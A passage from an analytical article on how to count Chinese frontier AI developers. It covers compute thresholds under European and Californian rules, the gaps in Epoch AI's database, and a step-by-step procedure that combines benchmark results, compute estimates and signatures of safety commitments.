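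All four models used less than half the computation of the European threshold and less than a twentieth of the Californian one. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, and the additional training was probably far too small to close the gap. A count based on either threshold would thus have left out R1 in the month it made DeepSeek famous. Export controls limited Chinese developers' access to chips, which gave them strong reasons to use less computation, and a threshold based on computation can miss capable models that were trained efficiently. If American officials are right that Moonshot trained its models on the output of American ones, that would be another way to approach the frontier with less computation.

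The European Act's threshold is based on computation, though the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. The article on Huxiu misreads the rule by treating Chinese frontier models with at least 70 billion parameters as subject to the full set of duties. A model that used all of its 70 billion parameters for every token and trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is still below the threshold.

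More recent models are much larger, and some have probably crossed the European threshold, but developers often don't publish the figures we need to tell which. Suppose a company says only that its new model has three trillion parameters. If 50 billion of them are active and the model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, training took 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below both thresholds. If 300 billion are active and it was trained on 60 trillion tokens, training took about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is above both.

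The calculation also leaves out post-training, such as the extra training that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. Neither the parameter count nor the original token count would reflect that change.

### Epoch AI's data

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, has already done much of this work. Its public database lists models with their developers, countries and, where possible, an estimate of the computation used to train them. It includes models from at least seven of the nine developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance), so only MiniMax and StepFun would still need to be checked.

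This coverage is as high as that of the Chinese commitments, and developers did not have to sign anything to be included. But the database is not a list of frontier developers either, because it includes older and smaller models that were important for research. Counting every Chinese organisation in it would give far too many frontier developers.

Filtering by computation can repeat the mistake it is meant to fix, because Epoch cannot estimate the figure for every model and leaves some entries blank. A spreadsheet filter for models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations drops the blank entries along with the models that are truly below the line. This excludes developers for being secretive, much as a list of signatories excludes them for not signing. Even where Epoch gives an estimate, it may be too uncertain to show which side of the threshold a model is on.

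### A procedure for a better count

A better count starts with models and considers signatures last. It needs no new research, only more care over the order of the work:

1. **Set a date and a standard.** For example, count a developer if its best model on 1 December 2026 is within six months of the leading model on a broad index. The exact number matters less than choosing it before looking at which companies it lets in.

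2. **Draw up candidates from test results.** Use at least two sources, such as Artificial Analysis's index and Epoch's database, and take each developer's best model, whether or not its weights are public. Then search separately for recent entrants and for closed models that the testers may have missed. Xiaomi and Meituan show how quickly a new developer can appear.

3. **Use computation as supporting evidence only.** Record a range when the developer has not disclosed enough for a single figure, and write "unknown" instead of leaving a blank. An unknown figure should never exclude a model that performs well.

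4. **Identify the companies.** For each developer, record the familiar name, the Chinese name, the legal name, the corporate group and the team that trains the models. Where possible, match Chinese companies by the 18-character registration code that each of them has, since translations vary and the code does not.

5. **Add the signatures.** Check the latest version of every list and give the date of the check. The European Commission, for instance, points to a list of the members of a taskforce for signatories of its code, which may include companies that joined after the launch. Use "signed", "signed through a subsidiary" and "not known to have signed", and reserve "declined" for cases with evidence of an invitation.

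6. **Publish a range, divided by country.** Name the developers that qualify under a strict standard and those that qualify only under a looser one. Report coverage for each country separately.

7. **Repeat the count after major releases.** Keep the old versions, so that readers can tell whether a developer has caught up or the compiler has changed the standard.

The evidence up to early December 2026 would support a count of three to twelve Chinese developers, with nine as a reasonable central figure. Moonshot would be near the top of the list, marked "not known to have signed".
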